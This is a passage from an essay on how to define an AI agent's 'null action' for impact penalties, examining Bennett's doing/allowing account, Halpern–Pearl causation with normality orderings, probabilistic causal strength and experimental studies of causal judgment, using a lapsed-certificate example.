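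Designers often avoid these questions by giving the agent a "no-op" action, but someone has to add the no-op to the list of actions and decide what it does. For a robot arm holding a glass above a table, the no-op could send no power to the motors, in which case the arm drops, or it could tell the arm to hold its position, in which case the motors have to work against gravity. Either could reasonably be called "doing nothing", and the physics of the arm does not determine which one should be.

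### Bennett's count of possible movements

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to separate doing from not doing without using norms or resting states. In *Morality and Consequences*, he describes the difference as one between "because he did" and "because he didn't". He proposes counting the ways a person could have moved.

Bennett's *Negation and Abstention* explains the idea with two stories about a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. In the first, a man pushes the vehicle and it rolls over the edge. In the second, the vehicle is already rolling, and the man could stop it by putting a rock in its path but does not. To classify his conduct, we look for the least informative fact about it that completes a causal explanation of the crash. This is the fact that he pushed in the first story, and the fact that he did not put the rock in place in the second. If he also walked away, that is more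 detail than the explanation needs.

Next, we ask what share of his possible movements would have made that fact true. Only a few of his possible movements would have pushed the vehicle, so "he pushed it" is a positive fact and he made the crash happen. Nearly all of his possible movements would have left the rock where it was, so "he did not put the rock in place" is a negative fact and he allowed the crash.

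There seem to be infinitely many movements of each kind, so Bennett compares how specific they are instead of counting them. For every movement that would put the rock in the vehicle's path, there are many equally specific movements that look like attempts to do so but narrowly miss. Many more movements have nothing to do with the rock. The movements that save the vehicle must therefore make up a tiny share of the total.

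This method does not refer to what the man ought to do, but it has a well-known problem with cases where someone keeps still. In Bennett's version of the case, a man called Henry is in a sealed room full of fine metallic dust. The dust will settle and close an electric circuit if he keeps perfectly still for two minutes, but not if he moves at all. Almost every way he could behave would keep the circuit open, so on Bennett's account Henry *makes* the circuit close by keeping still, though many critics think he merely allows it to close.

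The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two deadly versions of this case from the philosopher Warren Quinn. In one, the closed circuit sets off an explosion that kills a man called Bill. In the other, a motion detector sets off the explosion if Henry moves at all. In the second version, Bennett's account implausibly implies that Henry merely allows Bill's death if he waves an arm and triggers the bomb, because nearly every other movement would have had the same result.

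Bennett replies that stillness, like many movements, usually makes no difference, and that people wrongly assume the same in the rare cases where only stillness does. If Henry has to sweat and strain to keep still because he wants the circuit to close, his stillness feels more like something he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another of Bennett's examples, in which a person finds himself sitting on someone else's chest. She will suffocate if he stays still, but will be able to breathe if he moves at all. Most of us would say that he kills her by staying still. The example does not show that Bennett is right about the motion detector, but it is good evidence against treating stillness as the null action in every case.

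The other difficulty is measuring the range of possible movements. In *Most Ways I could Move*, Woollard argues that Bennett's method can lead to contradictions in which one set of movements is both larger and smaller than another. Woollard is sympathetic to the general approach and proposes a more mathematical measure to replace Bennett's.

A text generator seems to avoid this problem, because we can count its possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of texts exactly ten tokens long is

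50,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

Very few of these would renew a certificate, so "the agent did not renew" is a negative fact, and the silent agent allowed the site to go down. So far the count matches common sense.

But complete silence is a single output out of this enormous number, so it is about as specific as any behaviour could be. Suppose a monitoring program shuts the website down unless the agent sends some reply, even nonsense. This is Henry's situation again. Nearly every possible output keeps the site up, so by Bennett's count the silent agent *makes* the site go down, and the empty reply, the best candidate for a resting state, counts as an action.

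The result also depends on which options we count. If the designer gives the agent three options (renew, message a person, or stay silent), two of them let the certificate lapse. Bennett requires a very uneven division, so his method gives no answer. If the designer then adds twenty more tools that each renew the certificate in a slightly different way, most of the options lead to renewal. Letting the certificate lapse becomes the positive fact, although the agent's silence and its effects haven't changed.

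Woollard mentions a similar objection about a man who is almost completely paralysed. He can leave his finger where it is, press it down, or press it down further, and either press will call a nurse. Since those are two of his three possible movements, Bennett seems to classify calling the nurse as an omission. Woollard thinks a more careful account of which movements are possible can solve this. An AI agent's possible actions, though, depend largely on which tools its designer gives it.

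We could instead weight each output by its probability, so that twenty rarely used tools would make little difference. Bennett considered measures based on probability and on difficulty but could not make either work satisfactorily. We can at least obtain the probabilities for a language model, but they depend on its training and the prompt, so the same silence could count as an omission after one prompt and as an action after another.

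### Asleep or on autopilot

Even if Bennett's counting method worked, it would not identify a null action. It classifies behaviour in relation to one result at a time, and Bennett points out that it does not single out any one way of behaving. If a certificate lapses while one agent plays chess and another deletes a customer's files, both have omitted to renew it, but neither agent's behaviour is a sensible baseline for measuring side effects.

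The philosopher Alan Donagan does single out one behaviour in his rival account. He asks what would have happened if the person had abstained from intervening in the course of nature. On Bennett's reading, a person who abstains leaves the world to run as it would if they were "asleep or on autopilot", which can include some movement. If someone could suppress a sneeze but does not, the sneeze belongs to the course of nature. If Henry has a terrible itch and would naturally move, keeping still is an intervention.

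This is probably the closest the literature on doing and allowing comes to defining a null action without norms. It picks out a particular behaviour based on facts about what would happen without the person's agency. For people, being asleep and being on autopilot are also similar enough that we seldom have to choose between them.

For software, being asleep and being on autopilot can be entirely different. A suspended agent is asleep and renews no certificates. An agent that follows its existing schedule without any fresh decision is on autopilot, and it may renew every certificate on time. It is hard to separate the agent's real decisions from its routine operation, because a language model produces both in the same way, one token after another.

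The uniqueness test is therefore harder for norm-free defaults to pass. A chat model with no tools, which answers one message and then waits, comes close to passing because ending its turn immediately is a single behaviour that we can identify from how the system works. For an agent that runs on a schedule, uses tools or is halfway through a task, the tests give several possible defaults, and sometimes none.

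These tests do better on independence, since one can list a program's inputs, schedules and tools without referring to its duties. But independence is harder to maintain when a designer has to choose between the answers. A designer who chooses "finish the renewal" over "halt" because halting would leave the website without a certificate is relying on a view of what the agent should do.

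## Ranking possible worlds by how normal they are

Halpern and Hitchcock rank whole possible worlds by how normal they are, rather than looking for a resting state in the thing itself. The ranking fails the independence test if the modeller counts what people ought to do as part of "normal". But the theory has an exact rule for how defaults affect causation, and the rule works even when a variable has no single default value.

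### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The ranking is an addition to Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition, which Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, describe as perhaps the most prominent current definition of actual causation. It applies to a given causal model with given background conditions. Write [X ← x′] φ for "if we set X to x′ by an intervention, φ is true", and ¬φ for "φ is false". Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

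- AC1. X = x and φ are both true.
- AC2. We can split the variables into a group Z, which contains X, and a group W, and find a new value x′ for X and values w for the group W, such that
  - (a) [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ
  - (b) [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for the actual values.
- AC3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

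Z is roughly the set of variables on the causal path from X to the outcome, and W is the set of all other variables. Part (a) is the but-for test, except that we can change the variables in W first. Part (b) limits those changes. With X at its actual value, the outcome must still occur after the changes, even if we return some variables in Z to their actual values. Because X can be several events at once, AC3 is needed to stop "dropping a match and sneezing" from counting as a cause of the forest fire.

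The lightning satisfies both parts when the match is set to 0, because the fire then depends on the lightning, and lightning starts a fire whether or not anyone drops a match.

The backup assassin shows why (b) is needed. She came prepared (K = 1) but did not act (B = 0), because the first assassin had already poisoned the coffee (A = 1). To make the death depend on her preparation, we have to set A to 0. Part (a) then holds, since the victim would live if she had not prepared. But (b) must also hold when we put B back to its actual value of 0. With A = 0 and B = 0, nobody has poisoned the coffee, so the victim survives even though K is still 1. Part (b) therefore fails, and her preparation is not a cause.

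If an outcome simply depends on an event, the event passes the test with W empty, so the certificate's expiry and the agent's silence both count as causes of the outage.

*Searching for Actual Causes* notes that many extensions of the definition change AC2, and that researchers have not agreed on a final version. The theories of normality change AC2(a).

### Halpern's ranks

Halpern's 2008 version starts from an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller. When people imagine how an event might not have happened, they tend to change something exceptional about the situation and leave the routine parts alone. For example, someone who leaves work at 5:30 as usual and gets home late because of unusually bad traffic blames the traffic and doesn't think about how they could have left at 5:20.

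To capture this, Halpern gives each world a rank, written κ, which is a whole number or infinity. A world here is a complete list of the variables' values, and it need not obey the equations. Rank 0 means reasonably likely, rank 1 somewhat likely, rank 2 quite unlikely, and so on. "If p, then typically q" is true when q holds in all the lowest-ranked worlds where p holds. AC2(a) then gets an extra requirement, that the witness s must rank no higher than the actual world:

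κ(s) ≤ κ(actual world)

Halpern first considered requiring the witness to be strictly more normal than what actually happened, but dropped the idea because of close elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters seems to be a cause of the victory. But if all voting patterns are equally normal, no witness is strictly more normal, so none of them would count as a cause.

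The ranks can handle defaults that depend on circumstances. Billy is in a hospital with 100 doctors. Doctor 1 is responsible for him but forgets to give him his medicine, and he is still ill the next day. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, so the 2005 definition counts all 100 omissions as causes. Halpern suggests these ranks:

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| No doctor has Billy as a patient, and none treats him | 0 |
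| One doctor has him as a patient and treats him | 1 |
| One doctor has him as a patient, and nobody treats him | 2 |
| One doctor has him as a patient, and a different doctor treats him | 3 |

The actual world has rank 2. The witness against doctor 1 is a world where doctor 1 treats Billy, which has rank 1, so that omission is a cause. The witness against doctor 2 is a world where doctor 2 treats somebody else's patient, which has rank 3, so the rule excludes it. Halpern uses this kind of case to argue against Hall's and Hitchcock's practice of giving each variable one default setting, since treating Billy is normal for one doctor and abnormal for the others.

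However, the exclusion works only if the witness has to keep doctor 1 in charge of Billy. The 2005 definition lets us change that assignment too, and a world where doctor 2 is assigned to Billy and treats him has rank 1. We have to treat the hospital's rota as fixed to get the intended answer.

The ranks also fail to solve bogus prevention, the case they were meant to solve. Halpern gives rank 0 to coffee with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to coffee with one of them, and rank 2 to coffee with both. He concludes that the antidote did not cause the victim's survival, because a world with poison is less normal than the actual one. But the coffee contains only antidote in the actual world and only poison in the witness, so both worlds have rank 1. The rule allows ties, so it admits the witness and the antidote counts as a cause. To exclude the witness, we would have to rank poisoning as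 less normal than adding an antidote.

### Worlds that cannot be compared

Halpern and Hitchcock avoid this in *Graded Causation and Defaults* by replacing the numbers with a partial preorder, which can leave some worlds unranked relative to each other. They write s ⪰ t when s is at least as normal as t. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and if s ⪰ t and t ⪰ v, then s ⪰ v. If neither s ⪰ t nor t ⪰ s holds, the two worlds are incomparable, which is different from being equally normal. We write s ≻ t when s is strictly more normal than t, and s ≡ t when the two are equally normal.

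The added clause in AC2(a) is that the witness must be at least as normal as the actual world:

witness ⪰ actual world

An incomparable witness therefore fails. The ordering does not affect which counterfactuals are true, since the equations alone settle that.

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest comparing two worlds one variable at a time. One world is more normal than another if at least one variable takes a more typical value in it and none takes a less typical value. If some variables take more typical values in one world and some in the other, the two worlds are incomparable, unless there is a special reason to rank them.

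In bogus prevention, coffee typically contains neither poison nor antidote. The actual world is atypical because the coffee contains the antidote, and the witness is atypical because the coffee contains poison. The two worlds are therefore incomparable in normality, so the antidote is not a cause of survival. The assassin's change of heart has the same witness, so it isn't a cause either, and Halpern and Hitchcock are content with that result. The lightning and the match remain causes of the forest fire, because their witness is more normal than the actual world in both respects.

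The clause also separates causes from background conditions. A fire needs oxygen as much as it needs a lit match, but a world without oxygen is much less normal than ours, so oxygen is not a cause. In a laboratory chamber that technicians normally keep free of oxygen, the ordering changes, and the oxygen can count as a cause.

### Grading causes by their best witness

Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ordering to rank causes. A cause may have several witnesses, and a witness is best if no other is more normal. People should be more willing to call something a cause the more normal its best witness is compared with those of its rivals.

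In one of their examples, someone lights a match on a ship, some rum catches fire, the ship burns, the insurer loses a great deal of money, and an unstable executive at the insurer commits suicide. The suicide depends on the match only given four other unusual facts: there was rum near the match, there was other flammable material near the rum, this company had insured the ship, and the executive was unstable. The witness for the match must include all four. The best witness for the financial loss must include only the executive's instability, and can leave out the match, the rum and the other unusual facts. The loss is therefore a better cause of the suicide than the match. The match still counts as a cause, because its witness is slightly more normal than what happened. On this account, causation weakens along a chain as the number of unusual conditions grows, so a long chain of ordinary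 events need not weaken it much.

A person's grade as a cause can also depend on how badly someone else behaved. Suppose Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The best witness for Anne's negligence removes it and leaves Bob's conduct in place, while the best witness for Bob's conduct removes that and leaves Anne's negligence in place. If Bob was careless, which Halpern and Hitchcock treat as more typical than negligence, then Anne's witness is more normal and she is the better cause. If Bob acted out of malice, which they treat as less typical than negligence, then his witness is more normal and he is the better cause. This roughly follows the law, which often doesn't hold a careless person responsible when someone else deliberately exploits the danger.

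### Four views of the unwatered flowers

A homeowner goes on holiday in hot weather. Her neighbour does not water her flowers, and they die. Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, W be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and D be 1 if they die. (W is now a single variable, not the group in AC2.) The equation is

D = H × (1 − W)

and the actual values are H = 1, W = 0 and D = 1. This is the equation for the lapsing certificate with different letters.

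Only three worlds matter. In the actual world the weather is hot and nobody waters the flowers, so (H, W, D) = (1, 0, 1). The witness for the heat is a cool world, (0, 0, 0), and the witness for the neighbour's omission is one in which the neighbour waters the flowers, (1, 1, 0).

Philosophers agree about the equation and disagree about the omission. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that omissions are causes at all. David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer hold that they are genuine causes. Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give them a secondary status, and Sarah McGrath makes it depend on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock reproduce each position by changing only the ordering:

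| Position | Ordering | Is the heat a cause? | Is the omission a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes | cool ≻ actual ≻ watered | Yes | No |
| Omissions are full causes | cool ≡ watered ⪰ actual | Yes | Yes, and as good as the heat |
| Omissions are secondary causes | cool ≻ watered ⪰ actual | Yes | Yes, but a weaker one |
| It depends on a norm, and the neighbour had promised | watered ⪰ actual | Yes | Yes |
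| It depends on a norm, and there was no promise | watered is not ⪰ actual | Yes | No |

The heat is a cause in every row because a world with cool weather is always at least as normal as the actual one. The omission is a cause only in rows where a world with watered flowers is also at least as normal as the actual one. If omissions are full causes, the inaction of every other neighbour who could have watered the flowers is also a cause, even if nobody asked them to.

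Halpern and Hitchcock add that someone who thinks omissions are full causes could keep the third ordering and say that the gap in normality between the cool world and the watered world is small. But an ordering ranks worlds without measuring the gaps between them, so only the version with a tie expresses this view.

The first ordering comes from a general policy of treating not acting as more normal than acting, and that policy rules out every omission as a cause, however serious. A witness showing that an omission caused something must include the missing act. If acting is always less typical than not acting, the witness has a less typical value for that variable than the actual world does, so it cannot be at least as normal as the actual world under the variable-by-variable comparison, whatever else it changes. Under this policy, an AI agent could never count as causing an outage by staying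 silent, even if it ignored its only task.

The policy is also hard to apply because it may be unclear what counts as not acting. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether holding one's breath is an act or merely the absence of breathing. If an action hero survives poison gas by holding her breath, it is hard to say whether an omission saved her. A similar case is an agent that cancels its own scheduled renewal and then does nothing.

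An ordering can also suggest a null action, namely what the agent does in the most normal worlds where the certificate is due. Under the ordering in the first row, that is silence. If the agent is supposed to renew, and that makes renewal strictly more normal, the null action is renewal. If the worlds are tied or incomparable, there is no single null action. Allowing worlds to be left unranked solves bogus prevention, but it makes the uniqueness test harder to pass.

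### Norms that presuppose a cause

We can't use a norm to build the ordering if we have to know what caused what before we can tell whether someone broke it. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss an experiment on causal judgment in which a department rule forbids professors to take pens. We can tell that a professor has broken this rule without knowing what the missing pens led to. If the rule were "don't cause problems", we would first have to know whether the professor caused a problem, which is the question the ordering is supposed to help answer.

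"Have little impact" looks like a norm of the same kind, at least if an agent's impact means what the agent causes. Suppose a designer says that the agent behaves normally when it has little impact, and tries to use this to rank the two worlds in which the certificate is due:

- silent: the agent does not renew and the site goes down, (C, R, D) = (1, 0, 1)
- renewed: the agent renews and the site stays up, (C, R, D) = (1, 1, 0)

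Each world is the only witness for what the agent does in the other. Assume first that the silent world is more normal. If the agent stays silent, the witness is the renewed world, which is less normal, so the agent did not cause the outage and had no impact. If it renews, the witness is the silent world, which is more normal, so the agent caused the site to stay up and had an impact. Silence has less impact, so it is normal, as we assumed.

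If we assume instead that the renewed world is more normal, the same steps imply that a silent agent causes the outage and an agent that renews causes nothing. Renewal then has less impact, so it counts as normal, which is again what we assumed.

Each assumption confirms itself, so the norm gives no reason to prefer either one. A designer can avoid this circularity by setting a limit that anyone can check without deciding what caused what, such as a maximum number of messages per hour. Such a limit is more like the rule about pens. But somebody has to choose which quantities to limit, and a limit on messages doesn't cover letting a website go down.

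### The modeller's freedom

In the flowers example, changing the ordering was enough to produce any of the rival verdicts. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, concedes that a modeller can make any claim of actual causation false by ranking the actual world as strictly more normal than every other world, since no witness can then qualify.

If every world is equally normal, the clause admits every witness and the definition gives the same causes as the 2005 version. Any other ordering can only remove some of those causes or change their grades. A company could therefore clear its AI system of blame for an outage by declaring that what happened was normal, but it could not use the ordering to blame an event that the 2005 definition excludes.

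Halpern and Hitchcock expect readers to object that the ordering makes causation subjective, value-laden and dependent on social rules. They reply that the equations of a causal model are objective. But people use actual causation to assign responsibility, and Halpern and Hitchcock see no reason why it should be free of values.

They also deny that the choice of defaults is arbitrary, since people can defend and criticise it with reasons, as lawyers do. Halpern lists some of the considerations that psychologists have found to matter: how often something happens, whether it is moral, and whether it follows an agreed convention. The law has further standards. If a seat belt weaker than the law requires breaks in a fatal accident, a court can treat the belt as a cause of the death. If the belt met the standard but broke under extreme force, the court would blame the circumstances of the accident.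 Contracts set norms for those who sign them, and the standard in negligence law is what a reasonable person would have done.

This reply works well where people use causal models to argue. In court, each side can attack the other's defaults, and a judge or jury decides between them. With an impact penalty, however, the designer fixes the default in advance, and the agent then acts on it many times without anybody arguing the other side. Most of the reasons offered also fail the independence test, because they depend on a view about what someone should do. Of the considerations above, only frequency avoids this, but a new AI system may have little history from which to measure it.

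### Building an ordering from single variables

Nobody could write down a whole ordering by hand. With five yes-or-no variables there are 32 worlds, and about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways to put them in strict order. Halpern and Hitchcock (2012), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, show how to generate an ordering from much less information. For each variable, the modeller says which values are typical, given the variables that directly affect it. Two default rules fill in the rest:

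1. Normal Causality: it is typical for a variable to obey its equation.
2. Minimality: typical values of different variables are incomparable unless the modeller says otherwise.

For the forest fire, the modeller only needs to give the equation and say that lightning and arson are both atypical. A fire with only lightning is then incomparable to a fire with only arson. If the modeller adds that arson is more atypical than lightning, perhaps because it is illegal, the fire with only lightning becomes the more normal of the two. A prosecutor would also argue about particular events rather than rank entire worlds. She would tell the jury that nobody could have foreseen the lightning, or that a statute banned lighting fires in the forest at that time of year.

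In the certificate example, we could say that certificates are typically not due and that the website typically obeys its equation. Whether the agent's silence is a cause of the outage then depends only on what the agent typically does when a certificate is due, which the method doesn't specify. If the agent typically renews the certificate, the world where it renews is more normal than the one where it stays silent, so its silence is a cause. If it typically stays silent, its silence is not a cause.

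Normal Causality can supply an agent's default without any norms, because the agent's program determines what it will do. But a default set this way never counts the agent's routine failures as causes. Suppose a bug makes the agent skip every renewal, so that its equation is R = 0. Following the equation is typical, so skipping renewals is typical, and the agent's failure to renew no longer counts as a cause of any outage.

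Halpern and Hitchcock allow exceptions to both rules. For example, a professor may ignore a policy so reliably that the correct equation has him taking a pen, although taking one violates the norm. Because of such cases, they reject the philosopher Franz Huber's proposal to represent causal structure and normality with a single ranking. They also point out that the two differ in kind, because experiments can test the equations but cannot confirm that a normality ordering is correct.

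### Probabilities in place of an ordering

Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, accept that normality influences causal judgments but object to representing it with a bare ordering. One consequence they find too radical is that a typical event can never be a cause. As with omissions, the witness must replace the typical value with a less typical one. If an agent typically renews certificates, its renewal never counts as a cause of a website staying up. This holds even if nothing else would have kept the site up, whereas under Gallow's tracing rules the renewal failed to count as a cause only when there was a backup script.

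The main example is a contest in which you roll a ten-sided die. If it lands on 1, you win a car. If it doesn't, you get 100 more throws, and you win only if none of them lands on 1. Your first throw is a 1, so you win the car.

The first throw obviously caused you to win. Without it, your chance of winning would have been 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But a witness has to be a world where the first throw is not a 1 and you lose, which means that at least one later throw is a 1. Any particular throw landing on 1 is atypical, so the witness swaps one atypical event for another. The ordering therefore excludes every witness, because none is at least as normal as the actual world. Even if it admitted some, grading the throw by its best witness would count only one way of losing, when nearly all the possible sequences lose.

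Another of their examples is abstract, but a backup generator has the same structure. A storm cuts the power, the generator starts, as it always does when the power fails, and the lights stay on. The witness is a world where the power is off and the generator does not start. That world breaks the generator's equation, so it is less normal than what happened. The account therefore implies that the generator did not keep the lights on, which is absurd. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar case, in which a dam holds in heavy rain and saves a town. They suggest saying that it would not be atypical for a dam to break in such rain. The same answer would work for the generator, but it means adjusting the defaults until they give the right verdict.

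Beckers and Vennekens use probabilities instead. They measure the strength of a cause by multiplying two numbers:

strength = P(no effect, if we prevent the cause) × P(no cause)

The first number accounts for every way of losing, and the second makes unusual causes stronger. For the first throw, the strength is about 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. If you could win with anything from 1 to 6 on that throw, the strength would be about 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. So a typical event is still a cause, but a weaker one.

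They also keep frequencies and norms apart, whereas Halpern and Hitchcock combine them in one ordering. Each event has a probability of actually happening. If a norm applies to the event, it also has a probability with which it ought to happen, and the calculation uses that one instead.

Suppose a certificate is due for renewal and the agent renews only 20% of the certificates that it should. It stays silent and the site goes down. Renewal would certainly have prevented the outage, so the first number is 1. If normality is measured by frequency, the strength of the silence as a cause is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. If the operator's instruction to renew every certificate counts as a norm, the strength is 1 × 1 = 1. The formula shows how much the norm contributes, but somebody still has to decide whether the instruction counts as a norm.

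## How norms affect causal judgments, and whether they belong to causation

Experiments on ordinary causal judgments are part of the case for building norms into a theory of causation. Halpern and Hitchcock cite them in support of their ordering, but leave open whether norms *should* affect causal judgments. Both the experiments and that question matter for the null action. If people's judgments depend on what ought to happen, and not only on what usually happens, a designer can't take a default from them without having a view of what the system should do.

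### Pens, signatures and wires

In the best-known experiment (Knobe and Fraser 2008), a receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

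Each participant rated one statement, either that Professor Smith caused the problem or that the assistant did, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) report average ratings of 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant. If either had left a pen, there would have been no problem, so counterfactual dependence can't explain the gap. Frequency can't easily explain it either, because professors and assistants both typically take pens.

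*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a later version in which the department allows professors to take pens too. People were significantly less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem in this version, although taking pens was just as typical of professors as before.

Hitchcock and Knobe ran a much larger study with 3,422 people, including 327 who were philosophy professors or had philosophy doctorates. In one story, a hospital patient can receive a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign for it. The pharmacist properly confirms that the drug is in stock. The doctor signs although hospital policy forbids using the drug for the patient's condition, and the patient recovers. In another, a machine short-circuits if a red wire and a black wire touch its battery at the same time. The designers meant only the black wire to touch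 the battery, but one day both do.

Hitchcock and Knobe also discuss an earlier experiment about a factory where Lauren's job is to oil the machines and Jane's is not. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down.

| Outcome | Average rating for the norm-breaker | Average rating for the other candidate | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pens left | Professor: 5.2 | Assistant: 2.8 | 1 to 7 |
| Patient recovers | Doctor: 3.9 | Pharmacist: 2.5 | 1 to 7 |
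| Machine short-circuits | Red wire: 4.9 | Black wire: 2.7 | 1 to 7 |
| Machine breaks down | Lauren: 3.34 | Jane: 0.37 | 0 to 6 |

The doctor's rating is just below the midpoint of the scale, so people on average did not agree that the doctor caused the recovery, though they disagreed more about the pharmacist. The philosophers gave higher ratings but showed the same pattern, with 5.3 for the doctor and 3.5 for the pharmacist. They also gave the red wire 5.3 and the black wire 3.5.

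The red wire broke a functional norm, one about how a thing is supposed to work. Lauren's case, which Hitchcock and Knobe also treat as functional, most resembles the lapsing certificate, because neither she nor Jane oiled the machine, though either could have prevented the breakdown by doing so. The participants, 35 for each statement, still rated Jane near the bottom of the scale. They would probably distinguish similarly between an agent whose job is to renew a certificate and another program on the same server that could have renewed it. But AI agents differ from both wires and factory workers, and people may judge them differently.

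### When frequency and permission conflict

In the original pens story, professors and assistants both usually take pens, but professors aren't allowed to. Roxborough and Cumby changed the story in 2009 so that assistants don't normally take pens. The assistant's act is now permitted but unusual, while the professor's is forbidden but usual. People still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not. Icard and colleagues conclude that permission affected these judgments more than frequency did.

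Roxborough and Cumby had expected the assistant's rating to rise because the assistant was now behaving unusually, but the rating did not change significantly. The professor's rating was lower than in Knobe and Fraser's experiment, and Roxborough and Cumby took this as evidence that frequency matters after all. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, are unconvinced because one of the two experiments had only 18 participants, the participants were students in two different countries, and Roxborough and Cumby chose this comparison after their planned one showed no significant difference.

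Sytsma and colleagues also point out that "unusual" can mean unusual for a group or unusual for a particular person. Suppose that 90% of the philosophy professors at a university almost never smoke during seminar breaks, while the other 10% almost always do. When one of the smokers lights a cigarette during a break, she violates what Sytsma and colleagues call a population-level statistical norm but conforms to an agent-level one.

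They predicted that a group's habits and a person's own habits would have different effects, because they think that people use "cause" about agents mainly to say who is responsible. "Everybody was doing it" is a poor excuse, so a group's habits should make little difference. A person's own habits should matter, but in the opposite direction to what Hitchcock and Knobe's theory implies. Someone who habitually jaywalks seems more to blame for an accident than someone who does it once, because the habit made an accident more likely.

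They tested the first prediction with 151 people, who each read one of three versions of the pens story, and ran further studies on individual habits. Livengood and Rose summarise the results in *Experimental Philosophy and Causal Attribution*. How common the behaviour was in the group did not affect whether people called an action a cause, but they were *more* likely to do so when the action was typical of the person who did it.

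This creates a problem for defining an AI agent's default by its past behavior. If a bug makes the agent skip every renewal, its omissions never count as causes under a frequency-based ordering. But if people judge the agent as they judged the people in the pens story, they will see the habit as a reason to call the agent a cause. However, one story about pens is a narrow basis for a general claim, and frequency clearly affects causal judgments in games of chance, where nobody is responsible for the result.

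### A formula for causal strength

Icard and colleagues describe a board game in which Alex rolls two dice and flips a coin. He wins only if the coin lands heads and the dice total is high enough. In one version any total above 2 is enough, and in the other he needs more than 11. He gets heads and rolls a 12, so he wins in both versions. People were less inclined to say he won because of the coin flip when the roll he needed was unlikely. An unusual event can therefore reduce the credit people give to another cause, an effect called supersession.

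Breaking a rule can have the same effect. In another story, a motion detector goes off when Suzy and Billy are both in a room. People saw Suzy as less of a cause when Billy was not supposed to be there. But supersession disappeared when either event alone was enough, as when Alex needed either heads or the high roll, or when one person alone could set off the detector.

To explain these results, Icard and colleagues suppose that people imagine various ways things might have gone, and imagine normal ones more often. When people imagine the cause C as absent, they check whether it was necessary for the outcome. When they imagine it as present, they check whether it was sufficient. This gives

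strength = P(C = 0) × N + P(C = 1) × S

P(C = 1) is how often people imagine C happening, and P(C = 0) is how often they imagine it not happening. N is the probability that the outcome would have been absent without C if the other events had stayed as they actually were. S is the probability that the outcome occurs when C happens and the other events vary as they normally do.

When Alex needs both heads and a high roll, he would have lost without heads, so N = 1. S is the chance of the roll he needs. If people imagine heads half the time, the strength of the coin flip is

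- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 35/36 ≈ 0.99 if any total above 2 is enough
- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/36 ≈ 0.51 if he needs more than 11.

When either event is enough, he would have won on the dice alone, so N = 0. Heads guarantees a win, so S = 1. The coin flip's strength is then 0.5 whichever roll he needs, which explains why supersession disappears.

The formula also implies, surprisingly, that an abnormal event should seem *less* of a cause when two events both happened and either was enough for the outcome, because each event's strength then equals its own probability. Icard and colleagues call this abnormal deflation, and they found it in two new experiments. Halpern and Hitchcock's method of grading causes by their best witness does not predict it, because both events share the same witness, a world where neither happens, and so should be equally good causes.

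This implication may also help explain why people usually see actions as more causal than omissions. In *A Counterfactual Explanation for the Action Effect in Causal Judgment*, Henne, Niemi and colleagues (2019) argue that people more readily imagine someone not doing what they did than doing something they didn't do. They found that people judged the action to be more of a cause than the omission when the outcome needed both, but the reverse when either was enough. So people seem to treat not acting as something like a default, but Lauren's high rating suggests that having a job to do can outweigh this.

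The formula applies to the certificate case because an outage requires both an expiry and the agent doing nothing. Suppose people imagine the certificate being due half the time. If they base the agent's probabilities on its record of renewing 20% of the certificates it should, they imagine the agent doing nothing 80% of the time. If they instead use the operator's instruction to renew every certificate, they never imagine the agent doing nothing.

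| Source of the agent's probabilities | Strength of the silence | Strength of the expiry |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's record | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 |
| The operator's instruction | 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |

The expiry is the stronger cause going by the record, but the agent's silence is stronger going by the instruction. Icard and colleagues treat normality as a single notion that combines frequency with what ought to happen, but don't try to settle how the two combine. In a lecture abstract on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Knobe similarly describes ordinary normality as a mixture of how frequent something is and how good it is. People may well think this way, but a designer would still have to decide how much weight to give each part.

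### Why the concept might need norms

Hitchcock and Knobe explain the effect of norms on causal judgments by a tendency Kahneman and Miller described, which is that people change what was abnormal when they imagine how things might have gone. In one experiment, people read about a hand of cards and completed the sentence "The outcome would have been different if…". They were much more likely to strengthen the losing hand than to weaken the winning one.

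In another study, Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky told people about a Mr Jones, who was on his way home when a truck driver killed him. People who read that he had left work early that day tended to wish he had left at his usual time. Those who read that he had taken an unusual scenic route tended to wish he had taken his normal one.

In the pens story, people readily imagine the professor leaving the pen alone, see that this would have avoided the problem, and call him the cause. They may not go on to imagine the assistant without a pen.

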